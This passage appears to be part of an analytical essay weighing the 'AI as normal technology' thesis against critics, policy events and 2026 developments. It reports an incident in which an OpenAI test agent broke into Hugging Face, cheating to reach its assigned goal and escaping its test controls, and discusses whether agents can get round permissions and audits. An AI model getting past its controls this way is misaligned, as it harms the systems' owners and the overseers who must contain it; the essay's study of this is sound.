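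OpenAI has also changed the thesis. It applies "normal" to AI at around today's level and treats superintelligence as a later stage. Narayanan and Kapoor apply "normal" to systems far more advanced than today's, and consider superintelligence incoherent as usually conceived. A developer that adopted their whole argument would have to accept audits and give up its own forecasts. OpenAI adopted only the part that makes new rules seem unnecessary. The Jotwell review had predicted that the phrase would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

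Other developers don't want the label. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that a class of technology that "has never existed before" could arrive within two years. He added that slowing down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it.

There is little sign that the American government has adopted the normal-technology thesis. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it wins. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such language misdirects public concern and policy. In June of that year, the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and OpenAI had delayed a release at the government's request. Lawfare described these controls as a de facto kill switch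 with serious due-process problems. A month before the controls, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that governments that neglected resilience would end up taking such measures.

### Whether "normal" takes human control for granted

Many critics think the thesis assumes its conclusion. Calling AI a tool suggests that somebody is using it, and calling it normal suggests that people will manage it as they managed electricity. But the dispute is about whether people will stay in control as AI systems act more independently. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, concludes that AI isn't normal, partly because new capabilities emerge that even its developers did not expect.

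theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything that people can, including managing other AIs. Narayanan expects human work to shift from rowing the boat to steering it, but an AI that could do everything could steer too. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects to the label itself. The essay's future seems to contain systems that think with almost human flexibility, even if people allow them only to answer questions and not to act, and the critic finds it bizarre to call that normal.

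Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people, including the critique's author, want it to be true. Like the charge against developers, this point concerns motive and leaves open whether the thesis is true.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they wrote the original essay to state a worldview, not to defend a proposition against every objection. In the guide they say that many readers find its core "almost tautological", since the claim is only that a more capable model affects society through a long chain of causes, and that people can intervene along the way. But a near-tautology can't show that AI is easy to control, so that claim needs separate evidence.

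The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against the view of AI as normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide had placed the risks of AI in deployment rather than development, but this attack began as OpenAI's own test of how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, with no customer involved. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers consider the break-in the first real-world case of AI escaping human control.

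Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, gave a less dramatic explanation in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In his view the agent had not "gone rogue", because it did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. This partly fits the normal-technology thesis, since sealing a test environment properly is ordinary engineering. But it also means that a system can get past its controls without any wish to rebel, as long as it has a goal and enough skill to find a route the engineers missed. More capable models will find more such routes, so capability and power aren't as separate as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

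### What they said in 2026

Narayanan addresses some of these objections in his July keynote. Critics often imagine AI systems that own and run companies, and ask what would happen if those systems had bad aims. He replies that such a world would already be dystopian even if the systems were perfectly aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democracy. He thinks people who accept that future and rely on alignment to make it safe are working against safety. This is a good reply to anyone who considers AI-run companies inevitable, but a weaker one to people who fear that competition will push firms to hand over authority gradually. Narayanan accepts that preventing this will take policy, politics and a lot of hard work.

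He is also more guarded than he and Kapoor were in September 2025, when they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 he defended it as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. He still doubts that self-improvement would produce one. He argues that many of the limits on AI lie outside the laboratory, since a new medicine needs clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years no matter how quickly someone designs it.

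The keynote's claim about creativity has not held up well. Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. Four months later, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, notes that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Narayanan had also said that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and formal proofs are the clearest example of such results. But finding a proof is much harder than checking it, and mathematicians had failed to find this one for more than 150 years.

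The proof does less damage to the argument about slow change, because a theorem doesn't change how an organisation such as a hospital works. In the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had told readers that a new breakthrough should not make them more sceptical of their view, nor a disappointing model more sympathetic to it. They made that commitment in advance, so it isn't an excuse. Agents that finish day-long tasks are a more serious challenge because people can use them immediately, at least where software is the product. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by testing agents on messier work. In August they reported early evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

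### If AI systems are really agents

The view of AI as normal technology doesn't depend on calling AI a tool. Its economic half would apply equally to a brilliant new employee, who would also need training, access to the firm's systems and time to earn trust. Narayanan himself calls AI systems agents and leads a team that evaluates them. He compares the people who work with these agents to crane operators, but comparing them to managers who delegate work and check the results would illustrate his point equally well.

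The safety argument could still hold if AI systems are agents, provided they can't reliably get around the limits placed on them. Organisations control people, who are agents in every sense, with limited permissions, audits and the threat of dismissal. Similar limits could control an AI agent that chooses its own intermediate steps, even one with its own goals. If agents could usually get around such limits, the thesis would fail even if they were called tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will probably be broadly wrong rather than slightly wrong.

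If there were evidence that AI systems had feelings, the claim that people "should remain in control" would need a moral defence as well as a practical one, though the normal-technology view's predictions about slow adoption would not change. People already accept a moral defence of some control over animals and children, but not of treating either merely as a tool.

People currently keep some of their control over AI because of its limitations. Narayanan said in July that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. A hospital that wants a general-purpose agent for high-stakes decisions therefore needs a person to supervise it. If agents become reliable enough to have all three properties, the hospital will keep that person only if the law requires it or managers decide the job is worth paying for.
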